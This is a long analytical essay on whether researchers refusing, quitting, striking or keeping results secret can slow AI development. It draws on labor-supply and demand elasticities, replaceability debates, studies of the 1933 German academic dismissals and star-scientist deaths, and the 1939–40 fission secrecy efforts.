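# Withholding Expert Labor as a Lever on AI Development

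## Why scarce labor gives power, and how replacement removes it

Experts sometimes refuse to work on a technology because they think it is dangerous or wrong. Molecular biologists held off on certain gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s, physicists boycotted American missile defense research in the 1980s, and some Google employees quit in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applied AI to drone footage. More recently, researchers have resigned from leading AI companies over safety concerns. These are all withdrawals, in which experts stop supplying their work on a technology, whether by quitting, striking, declining a project or keeping results secret.

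Withdrawing expert labor may delay a capability, which is power over pace. It may also change what an employer or a government decides, which is power over policy, or draw public attention. Staff can make large gains in policy and attention without delaying the technology.

Experts' power over the pace of AI development depends on how hard they are to replace. If a tenth of the people able to do a job refuse to do it, the amount of work done usually falls by less than a tenth, because employers raise pay to fill the vacancies and the higher pay draws in people who were doing something else. Economists have a short formula for the size of this effect.

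### From a refusal to a shortfall

The formula uses two numbers. The first is labor supply elasticity, written s below, which is the percentage by which the number of available qualified workers rises when pay rises by 1%. A 10% raise brings in 1% more workers if s is 0.1 and 20% more if s is 2.

The other number, the elasticity of labor demand, describes how employers respond to wages. *Labor Demand Elasticities*, a chapter from a labor economics textbook, defines it as the percentage change in employment that follows a 1% rise in the wage. It is negative because employers hire fewer people when wages rise. Let d be its size without the minus sign. Economists call demand inelastic when d is below 1 and elastic when it is above 1. The chapter reports a short-run estimate of 0.53 for British manufacturing firms, and long-run estimates of 0.93 for British plants and 1.0 to 1.4 for British coal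 mines. These figures describe workers in general, so they are only a rough guide to demand for physicists or machine learning researchers.

Now let a share x of the workers withdraw. Pay rises by some percentage p. Employers respond by cutting the number of people they want by d × p. On the other side, supply has dropped by x, but the raise has brought back s × p. The market settles where the two reductions match:

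d × p = x − s × p, which gives p = x / (d + s)

Employment has fallen by d × p, so:

fall in employment = x × d / (d + s)

With x at 10%, the results look like this.

| Demand elasticity (d) | Supply elasticity (s) | Rise in pay | Fall in employment | Share of the gap that new people fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4% | 2% | 80% |
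| 0.1 | 0.5 | 16.7% | 1.7% | 83% |

The right-hand column, s / (d + s), is the simplest measure of replaceability, the share of a departing worker's contribution that other workers or machines would supply instead. It counts only what other workers would supply. Machines affect d, the elasticity of demand, and asking why demand is much less elastic for some workers than for others shows how.

### When a group of workers can push up its pay

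The standard answer goes back to two British economists, Alfred Marshall and John Hicks. The textbook chapter gives their four laws as conditions that make labor demand elastic. Turned round, they describe a group of workers in a strong position, one that can demand more without losing many jobs:

- Customers go on buying when the price of the product rises, because the product is essential or has no close rival.
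- Employers cannot easily use machines or other workers instead.
- Such substitutes as exist are themselves scarce, so their price climbs as employers turn to them.
- The group's pay is a small part of total cost, so even a large raise barely shows in the final price.

Unionized garment workers in New York City did not meet the first two conditions. Foreign clothing competed with theirs, and employers could move the work to cheaper nonunion labor in the South or abroad. The chapter attributes the union's historically moderate wage demands to these weaknesses. It also stresses that most groups lose bargaining power over time. A city that requires a lifeguard at every public pool cannot drop lifeguards this summer, however expensive they become, but over the years it can build fewer, larger pools that need fewer lifeguards.

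The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another while output stays the same. It is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. In AI research, the inputs that might replace human researchers are computing power and AI systems. A complement is an input that another input needs to be useful, so a shortage of either limits output. When σ is zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like pilots and aircraft, and spending more on one cannot make up for a lack of the other.

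Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare put most of the Hicks-Marshall conditions into one line. If k is the group's share of total cost and η is the size of the elasticity of demand for the product, then, with constant returns to scale:

d = (1 − k)σ + kη

The left-hand term is the substitution effect, in which employers make the same amount with fewer of these workers. The right-hand term is the scale effect, in which higher costs raise the price, so customers buy less and employers make less. The equation also shows that a small cost share makes demand less elastic only if η is larger than σ, a condition on the cost-share rule that the textbook chapter puts in a footnote. If employers can replace the workers more easily than customers can give up the product, a small cost share doesn't protect the workers. *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand* (Chirinko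 and Mallick, 2006) corrects an error in Hicks's original derivation and shows that, after the correction, one of Marshall's four rules no longer holds in general.

Splitting d in two changes the answer to the opening question, because employment can fall by more than output does. Suppose the experts account for a fifth of a project's cost and σ and η are both 0.5, which makes d 0.5. If s is also 0.5, a withdrawal by a tenth of the experts raises their pay by 10% and cuts their employment by 5%, as in the table. But a 10% raise for a fifth of the budget increases total cost by only 2%, which reduces output by 1% when η is 0.5. Employers make up for the rest of the lost labor by using more of other inputs.

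That example assumes employers can buy unlimited amounts of the other input at a steady price. At the opposite extreme, the experts are strict complements to everything else in the laboratory and no raise brings in anyone new (s is zero), so output drops by the full tenth. Most of the argument about whether experts can slow a technology is about where a given field lies between these two extremes.

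Employers have substituted for lost labor on a national scale. At the end of 1964, the United States ended the program that brought in Mexican farm workers, known as braceros. If farming techniques do not change, theory predicts that the remaining farm workers' wages will rise. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states with different exposure to the change and rejected that prediction. Growers had adopted techniques that needed less labor and had shifted to other crops. This is a clean example of an industry adapting to the loss of many workers, although the braceros did not choose to leave and did farm work rather than research.

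### How fast new experts appear

The supply side looks more promising for scientists, at least at first. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that the supply of research workers is quite inelastic. When the American government spends more on research, a significant part of the money goes into higher salaries for existing scientists, particularly physicists and aeronautical engineers in defense-related work. Goolsbee estimates that ignoring this leads people to overstate the effectiveness of research spending by 30 to 50%. If extra money cannot quickly produce more scientists, employers cannot rely on it toKquickly replace those who walk out.

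Kuehn and Salzman explain that engineers need a long and highly prescribed education, so supply can't quickly catch up with demand, and pay can shoot up in the meantime. High pay then attracts students, who graduate some years later, sometimes into a glut. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Ryoo and Rosen, 2004) modeled the American profession and found enrollment "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects.

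The value of s therefore depends on how much time has passed since the withdrawal. A field might match the top row of the table in the year of the withdrawal, with employment down by 8.3%, and the third row once a new cohort has trained, with employment down by 2%. The refusers would have delayed the work for about as long as it takes to train replacements. Training time varies enormously, and it tends to shrink as a field matures and its methods get into textbooks.

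### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts workers and treats them all as equally capable. In practice, replacements may be less capable than the people they replace. They also take time to become useful, even when fully qualified, because much of what a research group knows is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and contact with practitioners and which documents do not convey. For example, a newcomer can read a laboratory's papers in a week and still be unable to make its equipment work.

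The best measurement of what an employer loses when a particular worker leaves comes from unexpected deaths, because people otherwise tend to leave for reasons connected with how the firm is doing. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger and Heining (2022) used German social security records to study about 34,000 small firms in which a worker under 65 died unexpectedly. They excluded workers who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the preceding five years, and compared each firm with a similar one where no worker had died.

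The firms were short by an average of 0.34 of a worker in the first year, and Jäger and Heining could detect no gap after that. Measured by headcount, the dead worker was replaceable within about two years. But the firms also raised the pay of their remaining staff to keep them, which would make no sense if outsiders were just as good. From the size of these raises, Jäger and Heining estimated that replacing a worker cost around two years of that worker's salary. Earlier surveys of hiring and training costs had typically found a cost of about one month's pay.

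Specialists were harder to replace. When a worker in a highly specialized occupation died, colleagues in the same occupation gained about €320 a year in the short run, while colleagues in other occupations lost about €360. The loss is consistent with their work being complementary to the specialist's, and so worth less to the firm without it. Among the more specialized occupations, colleagues in the same occupation gained about €440 where few people nearby did that work, and €110 where many did.

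The study is only a partial guide to what happens when experts withhold their labor. Its firms had between 3 and 30 full-time employees, and the typical worker who died had completed an apprenticeship but had no degree. The data don't cover output, so a firm back at full headcount may still have been producing less. Most importantly, each firm lost only one person, so the remaining colleagues could show the newcomer how things were done. If an entire team leaves on the same day, none of its members are left to train the replacements, and the firm probably loses a good deal more than the sum of the individual losses. Neither the formula nor the German data shows how much more.

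### "Someone else will do it"

A common objection to turning down a job on principle is that someone else will take it. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out this argument carefully in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), a paper about whether altruistic graduates should take lucrative jobs and give the money away. In one example, a graduate named Sophie could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. Charity jobs are competitive, though, and if she declines, the next candidate will save nine. Sophie would therefore save one additional life a week by taking the job.

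The same subtraction applies to harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. Someone else would have done the job, so Sophie's presence doesn't raise the company's emissions. It may lower them a little, since Sophie cares about the climate and MacAskill supposes that the typical petroleum engineer does not. On this reasoning, refusing the job achieves nothing and might make things slightly worse.

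The argument assumes, as MacAskill says, that more people want these jobs than there are jobs. It is strong where that is true. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, written for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of medical training in Britain, where the number of places is more or less fixed and there are more qualified applicants than places. One more or one fewer applicant doesn't change how many doctors qualify. The same analysis leads to the opposite conclusion for very specialized posts. If an employer cannot find enough suitable people, one person's decision to accept or refuse a job changes the size of its workforce by close to one worker.

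Most jobs lie in between, and there the formula applies to a single person as well as to a tenth of the workforce. One new entrant adds between zero and one job to a field, or half a job if supply and demand respond equally to pay. One refusal subtracts the same amount. If a thousand refusals would remove five hundred workers from a field, then one refusal removes half a worker on average, though most refusals change nothing and a few make an employer give up on a post. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, commenting on an essay by the programmer Ben Kuhn, put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8 of a job.

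Kuhn raises a further objection in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*. Some firms, such as the trading firm Jane Street, have no set number of posts and hire every applicant who is good enough. If a good candidate turns such a firm down, no runner-up gets the place, and the firm is one person smaller. Paul Christiano argued in the comments that firms set their hiring bar according to how crowded their field is, so as people leave the field, the bar drops and others get in. Christiano seems right about the long run, but Kuhn may be closer to the truth in the months after a walkout, before firms have lowered the bar. Those months could matter when a technology is developing quickly.

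Early promoters of the argument have also backed away from it. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) includes an apology for having presented the idea too simply. The argument proves only that a worker's true effect is smaller than the visible one, not how much smaller. If the visible effect is a great deal of harm, even half of it is still a great deal. The employer may fail to fill the post at the salary on offer, or the second-best candidate may be much worse than the best. And when someone takes a job, the person who would otherwise have taken it is free to do something else, with effects that are hard to trace.

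There are also moral replies that would hold even if replacement were perfect. One, from the 2015 post, is that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man called George who is offered work at a chemical weapons factory and learns that the next candidate would pursue the research with far more zeal. Williams thought George's deepest commitments still gave him a strong reason to refuse, and MacAskill agrees in George's case. But that reason concerns George's integrity, and his refusal would not delay the weapons.

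In the simple model, a hundred refusals have about a hundred times the effect of one, as long as they make up a small share of the workforce. The effect per person grows as more people refuse, because fewer are left to replace them. If the elasticities of labor demand (d) and supply (s) stay constant, the share of employment that remains after a fraction x of workers withdraws is (1 − x) raised to the power d / (d + s). With d and s both at 0.5, a withdrawal by a tenth of the workers cuts employment by about 5%, and one by nine-tenths cuts it by about 68%, where simple multiplication would give 45%.

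In that second case, however, pay has risen tenfold. The same raise that attracts outsiders also tempts refusers to return, and each of them can correctly reason that one defection will hardly matter. A mass refusal therefore has to last even as the pay for abandoning it rises. In the formula, x is the share still refusing after hearing the new offer.

### Why strong bargainers may slow nothing

When a tenth of the workers withdraw, pay rises by 16.7% in both the top and bottom rows of the table, but employment falls by 8.3% in the top row and only 1.7% in the bottom row. The employer in the bottom row needs these workers badly (d is only 0.1), so it pays what it takes to replace most of those who leave.

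The Hicks-Marshall conditions describe where a union can win large raises, but they are a poor guide to where a refusal to work will delay a project. Employers are willing to pay more when the work is essential and when it takes up a small share of the budget. That willingness gives staff power over their pay, but it also helps the employer fill their posts if other qualified people exist anywhere. Refusers can slow a technology only if the employer can't hire replacements at any salary and nothing else can do the work.

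Power over policy is easier to gain. An employer deciding whether to give way to its staff compares the cost of the concession with the cost of losing them. At two years' salary per departure, plus stalled projects, losing them can easily cost more than one contract is worth. Competition makes departures more damaging, because a company falls behind when its researchers join a rival. The field as a whole loses almost nothing, so a threat to leave can put great pressure on a company without threatening the technology.

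Most writing on the power of AI staff concerns their bargaining power with employers. Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) borrows a distinction between "exit", quitting the job, and "voice", raising complaints and bargaining over them from inside. It argues that AI researchers have substantial bargaining power because their employers depend on highly skilled people and cannot easily withstand a failed negotiation. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) also points to high demand and limited supply, and cites the pressure from Google's staff over Project Maven as an example. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) describes an acute shortage of AI skills, with rising rewards for those who have them. This is good evidence of power over pay and decent evidence of power over policy. It is little evidence of power over the pace of AI development, since a shortage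 that makes companies compete hard for people also draws new people into the field.

### Quitting, striking, declining and keeping secrets

Quitting takes labor away from one employer, but not necessarily from AI development as a whole. A researcher who continues the same work at a competitor has withdrawn no labor from the field and may have spread some tacit knowledge by moving. Researchers who quit also give up their influence inside the company, and much of the debate over whether worried researchers should leave AI companies is about that loss.

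Strikers stop work together and intend to return. Because everyone stops at once, the employer loses the team's shared knowledge as well as its labor, and replacing a whole staff for a few weeks rarely makes sense. A strike is therefore an effective way to change an employer's mind, but it does little to delay a technology because the work resumes when the strike ends.

Someone who declines a project keeps their job and works on something else. The employer can give the project to a more willing colleague or leave it to another company. Declining is a smaller sacrifice than quitting, so more people may be prepared to do it, and it can still stop a project if enough people with the required skill refuse.

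Secrecy works differently from the other three. A scientist who keeps a result back may work as hard as ever, and the number of people in the field stays the same, but each of them has to rediscover more alone. This can be a real obstacle when the knowledge is tacit, because outsiders cannot pick it up without contact with someone who has it. Secrecy gives little protection to a result that fits on a page. A refusal to work loses force gradually as replacements arrive, but such a secret loses nearly all of its force once someone else finds the answer and publishes it.

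## What happened to research when scientists were dismissed, died or were cut off

The German study of unexpected deaths had no data on what firms produced. Scientists' output is easier to measure, at least roughly, from their papers, citations and patents. Here too, economists have looked for losses unrelated to how the work was going, such as those caused by a purge, a sudden death or a war.

Losing a scientist can set back the students, coauthors, department or country left behind. It may also set back the whole field, if nobody else does the work or somebody does it only later. A technology slows only if the whole field is set back, but most of these studies measure local losses.

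### The German dismissals of 1933

In April 1933, just over two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most university professors. Having one Jewish grandparent was enough to be dismissed. By the end of 1934, Germany had dismissed 13.6% of its physicists, 13.1% of its chemists and 18.3% of its mathematicians. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin lost 5 of 13, while Hamburg and the University of Munich lost none. The departments that lost nobody give an idea of how the others would have fared without the dismissals.

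*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) uses this contrast to study 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates at German universities between 1923 and 1938. It rates each department by how often other researchers cited its professors. When the dismissals lowered that rating by one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely departments differ), a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal fell by about 13 percentage points, from an average of 24%, and the chance of ever becoming a full professor fell by 10 points, from an average of 19%. Some of these careers ran into the 1980s, so the harm to students could last their whole working lives.

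Most of the posts took years to refill. Few suitable mathematicians were free, and the states did not want to pay a successor's salary on top of the dismissed professor's pension, so a university could appoint a successor only if the former holder gave up the pension. An employer that badly wanted replacements would presumably have found a way round this rule. When the Nazi education minister asked the Göttingen mathematician David Hilbert how mathematics was doing there without its Jewish influence, Hilbert replied that there was "really none any more."

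Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians through the purge and found that those who kept their posts in heavily hit departments did not become less productive than those elsewhere. The version published in 2012 reported that even very high-quality scientists had no effect on the output of their local colleagues. The dismissals did reduce the output of coauthors, many of them at other universities. The 2009 paper estimates that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Coauthors who had not written with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years showed no measurable loss.

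A department's total output still falls when its members leave, even if the remaining members work as well as before. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared this loss with bomb damage to universities in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital, such as buildings, reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect faded. The effects probably differ because good scientists attract other good scientists, so a department that loses its best people also loses future recruits.

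This is strong evidence that scientists are hard for a particular university to replace, but much weaker evidence about science as a whole. Waldinger notes that, according to careful quantitative work, the dismissals contributed only mildly to the shift of scientific leadership from Germany to the United States.

### When a leading scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent academic life scientists in the United States who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The sample contains 5,267 pairs of a star and a coauthor. For comparison, the economists chose coauthors of living stars who were at a similar career stage and had similar publication records.

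After a star scientist died, coauthors' output, weighted by journal influence, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The decline became statistically clear only after three or four years. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors took time to use up the star's last ideas, and that many did not feel the star's absence until they next applied for a grant.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the stars had been an irreplaceable source of ideas. Coauthors who worked on the topics closest to the star's lost 12.2%, and those whose star had been very heavily cited also lost more than average. Working at the same institution made no difference. Coauthors of stars with ties to grant review panels lost no more than others, which suggests that losing help with grants does not explain the decline. The researchers could not rule out other kinds of patronage, such as influence over journal editors.

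The 2008 study followed only coauthors, so it could not show what other scientists did. The researchers did raise the possibility, reported by MIT News at the time, that another group might expand to replace the one that shrank. The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, two of whom had worked on the 2008 study, later tested this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* The paper examined 452 deaths of star scientists, some sudden and some expected, and the 3,076 narrow subfields in which those stars had worked. An algorithm grouped papers by subject, using their keywords, titles and abstracts, so a subfield could include people who had never met the star. The paper compared these subfields with 31,142 similar ones in which living stars worked.

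After the star died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had been writing only about 11% of the papers, so their decline reduced the subfield's output by about 2.3%, while the others' increase added about 7.7%, for a rough net gain of 5.4%. The economists' direct estimate was a gain of 5.2%, too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The increase built up gradually and fully offset the collaborators' decline after five years.

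Most of the extra papers came from researchers who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive. These newcomers took on its central questions using newer ideas from elsewhere, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Stars had rarely kept them out by controlling money or journals, since in the five years before death only three of the 452 had sat on grant review panels and three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a prominent scientist. If so, the star's presence had been discouraging some of the work that later replaced the star's own.

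The recovery was less complete than these figures suggest. The counts leave out the star's own papers, so they show that other people kept the subfield going but not that they made up for everything the star would have written. The newcomers also wrote less in other subfields as they wrote more in the dead star's, so their total output did not rise. Losing work in other subjects, though, does little to help someone who wants to slow one particular technology.

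### The scientific boycott after 1914

During the First World War, most scientists kept working but were cut off from one another's results. Journals from enemy countries arrived late, and organizers canceled international conferences or held them for one side only. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and the other Central Powers to punish them for their part in the war effort. Because the Allied scientists chose to withhold cooperation, the boycott is a closer parallel to experts withdrawing their labor than deaths or purges are.

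Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the World War I break in scientific exchange using papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The share of citations going to recent research from the opposing camp, relative to research from home, fell by about 85%. Scientists were more likely unaware of the new results than refusing to cite their enemies, because citations to the enemy's prewar work did not drop in the same way.

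Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on leading research from the other camp, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on leading research from home, such as American biology. After 1914 the American biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Across all countries, scientists in fields that had relied on the other camp also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The losses were at least twice as large for those who had depended on the top 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3%. The number of papers fell far more for highly productive scientists than for less productive ones.

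The estimates adjust for general wartime disruption, but they still combine the effects of the war and the boycott, so the boycott alone may have done much less. The American biochemists were on the side that organized the boycott. Scientists who end an exchange of results also lose access to the other side's results, and those at the frontier lose the most.

The more recent war in Ukraine has had some of the same effects. Ganguli and Waldinger found in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists' collaborations with Russians fell by more than 40% after the Russian invasion, and that they published about 10% fewer papers. The drop in papers cannot be attributed to lost collaboration alone, because the war also damaged buildings and equipment at 22% of top universities and drove some researchers abroad.

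### Where the missing scientists went

Most of the mathematicians whom Germany dismissed emigrated soon afterward, and the largest group eventually settled in the United States. Aid organizations began finding posts for displaced scholars as early as April 1933. Eminent mathematicians often managed without such help, while older and less well-known ones struggled. Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2022) found in *Persecution and Escape* that dismissed academics were more likely to emigrate if they had more professional ties to people who had left in 1933 and 1934.

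*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compares American patenting in the research fields of the chemists among these émigrés with American patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patents by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Patenting stayed at a higher level into the 1950s, according to *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Moser and colleagues found that the increase came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to their fields, not from existing inventors becoming more productive. The United States therefore gained part of what Germany lost, and not only in chemistry, since several émigré physicists were at the core of the American atomic bomb project.

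More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to the NBER's summary of the research. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared Americans whose research overlapped with Soviet work with those whose research did not. Those with overlapping research became less productive, wrote fewer outstanding papers, and were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. Soviet work made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total amount of mathematics grew greatly.

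The most likely explanation for the contrast with chemistry is that mathematicians compete for a limited number of university posts and limited journal space, so one person's success can displace another's. The number of patents has no similar limit. If posts are the constraint, one mathematician's departure should do the field little harm because another can take the post, as with applicants to British medical schools. Borjas and Doran studied arrivals rather than departures, so this is an inference from their result.

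### From a local loss to a delay

The large, lasting losses in some of these studies are consistent with the recoveries in others. A coauthor loses a partner whose particular ideas no newcomer can supply, and a university loses someone who may now work for a rival. Neither loss is much evidence about the field's total output, which also includes the work of the newcomers and the émigrés.

If a technology needs a fixed amount of research and the whole field produces 10% less for five years before recovering, the technology arrives about six months late. If the 10% loss were permanent, ten years' work would take just over eleven years. The loss after a star scientist's death is much smaller. If the people who write 11% of a subfield's papers produced 20.7% less for five years, the subfield would fall about six weeks behind, even if no newcomers arrived.

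That figure leaves out the star's own work and treats all papers as equally useful. If the technology requires one scientist's insight, losing that scientist delays it until someone else has the same insight, which could take years. None of these studies measured when a particular discovery was made.

Fields differ in how open they are to newcomers. In a very young field, the star and a few collaborators may be almost the only people who can do the work, so a local loss is nearly a loss to the whole field. In the 2019 study, fewer outsiders entered subfields whose members were tightly connected or whose surviving leaders had more influence over funding, though most of these differences were too uncertain to count as firm findings. Two of the study's limits apply to AI companies. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to research that depends on expensive, specialized equipment,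 where insiders are likely to inherit control, and they leave open whether the pattern holds in industry.

### How far a refusal would resemble these losses

The German law happened to remove many of the best people. The dismissed mathematicians made up 18% of professors but produced 31% of publications in leading journals and 47% of citation-weighted publications. In a refusal, people would leave because of conscience instead. If they were typical of their profession, a walkout of the same size would remove well under half as much citation-weighted work. The loss could approach the German one if the most accomplished researchers were also the most worried or the most able to afford to leave.

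In another respect, a refusal takes more from a field than a dismissal does. Germany's émigrés continued their research elsewhere, but a researcher who sincerely objects to a technology will not work on it anywhere. The loss is more like a death, except that the researcher can change their mind. Someone who leaves one company over its conduct and does the same work at another is more like an émigré, and the chemists' experience suggests that such a move may even draw new people into the work.

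Experts who withhold their labor usually give some warning. Of the 452 scientists in the 2019 study, 229 died after a long illness and 185 died suddenly. Those who expected to die could have prepared close colleagues to take over, but outsiders entered the subfield after both kinds of death, and the main results held for each group separately. Warning seems to have made little difference in academic biology, where nobody is in charge of filling a gap in a subfield. It would probably matter more to an employer, who could start hiring and have departing staff train their successors.

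A death also gives other scientists no reason to avoid the subject, and the newcomers in the 2019 study entered a field that nobody had condemned. Refusers, by contrast, often say publicly that the work is dangerous or wrong, and if potential replacements believe them, fewer will come forward. In the supply and demand formula, this makes labor supply less elastic, so the same number of refusals removes more labor. This effect is probably the best reason to think that a refusal could achieve more than these studies imply. None of them tests it, though, and the publicity might equally attract replacements by making the vacancies better known.

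A refusal over safety would also remove the researchers most worried about the technology and replace them with people willing to do the work. Deaths and the German dismissals removed scientists regardless of whether they thought their research was dangerous. After a star scientist died, the subfield grew mostly through papers that did not build on the star's research. If the same happened after a walkout, the refusers might delay the technology by only a few weeks while giving up much of their say in how others develop it.

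## Nuclear weapons: from a few physicists to a widespread skill

In early 1939, scientists had just discovered fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron strikes it. Atomic energy depended on whether each split released more than one new neutron, because those neutrons could then split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Such a reaction might provide power for a city or an explosion large enough to destroy one. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris and a group at Columbia University in New York, which included the Italian refugee Enrico Fermi, were the only ones close to finding out. Experts will rarely have a better chance of holding back a technology than in a field this small. By 1967, however, a few physicists who had just finished their doctorates had designed a credible bomb using published literature.

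### Szilard's pact and the French refusal

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries show dangerous results only to one another. Leading British physicists disliked the secrecy and thought his chain reaction would not work. They were right about the version he then had in mind. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard again urged secrecy. Fermi replied "Nuts!" because he doubted that a chain reaction would ever happen.

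In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. In February, Szilard wrote to Joliot that some physicists in New York might soon ask for a halt to publication, and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission research but not secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

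The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. As they finished writing it up, German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, persuaded Fermi to ask the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay the Columbia papers. With a few friends, Szilard then organized a wider pact. Physicists would still send papers to journals, and editors would record the dates to protect each author's claim to have been first, but would not print the papers. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr agreed too, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

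Joliot and his colleagues refused in early April. Joliot believed in open, international science, and the group found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to such an unprecedented agreement. As far as they knew, its only backers were two refugees on the fringes of physics at Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. A mistaken American press release had also led them to think the main result was already out.

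Later that month, *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Many physicists now took chain reactions seriously. One of them warned the British government, and others wrote to two German ministries. Weart thinks the news may also have prompted Soviet physicists to approach their Academy of Sciences.

Szilard had won over most of the laboratories he needed, but one group's decision to publish was enough to defeat the pact.

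Weart judges that the effort came within an inch of success and "failed disastrously," which may overrate what silence could have done. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, people already widely knew in 1939 that a bomb of awesome power had come closer. An industrial physicist in Berlin also independently alerted the German army to fission. The pact would probably have delayed the first official programs only until another laboratory counted the neutrons, perhaps a matter of months.

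### How the journals fell silent

Szilard kept withholding what he could. In February 1940 he finished a paper concluding that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it. He persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. He also suggested paying young physicists who kept quiet, because they were giving up publications their careers depended on. The US government's uranium committee did nothing about secrecy, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

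They did so that summer. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just joined a division of the National Research Council. He got himself made chairman of a subcommittee on uranium and, on his own initiative, wrote to journal editors asking to see any paper on fission before they printed it. His committee circulated sensitive papers to a limited group and promised to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement.

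The plan resembled the one that had failed a year earlier, but circumstances had changed. France was collapsing, and physicists in the warring countries had already stopped publishing. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months before. Breit also had an official-sounding position and needed to persuade only the editors, who were far fewer than the authors. By then, though, the basic facts of fission were in print. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* had published an important step toward plutonium, because the Berkeley researchers who reported it had not seen its connection to fission.

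### Did the silence mislead Germany?

The most valuable secret of 1940 was that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, a rare kind of water that is expensive to produce. After Fermi and a colleague measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of the Columbia group eventually asked him to keep the figure secret.

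German physicists never got a reactor to work. They had chosen heavy water and could not obtain enough of it. Weart argues that they gave up on graphite because their measurements wrongly suggested that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and that Fermi's withheld figure would have corrected the mistake. If so, withholding it might have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, still gives the usual account, in which Germany dropped graphite because of an error by the physicist Walther Bothe.

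Later research has considerably weakened this story. The historian Mark Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990), points out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, soon found that Bothe's conclusion was flawed because he had not accounted for boron, a strong neutron absorber, in the graphite. Hanle told the Army Ordnance Office, which ran the project. The office took his results fully into account but still chose heavy water, because pure graphite in bulk looked far too expensive and Germany now occupied Norway, which had a heavy water plant.

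Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements with modern values. Both the Americans and the Germans had used a wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, which distorted their results. After correction, the German graphite absorbs nearly twice as much as the best American graphite (7.7 against 4.1 millibarns, compared with 3.2 for pure carbon). Bothe was therefore right that the graphite he had was impractical. The American graphite was better mostly because it was made from an exceptionally pure raw material from Pennsylvania. German manufacturers had also used American material until imports stopped in January 1940.

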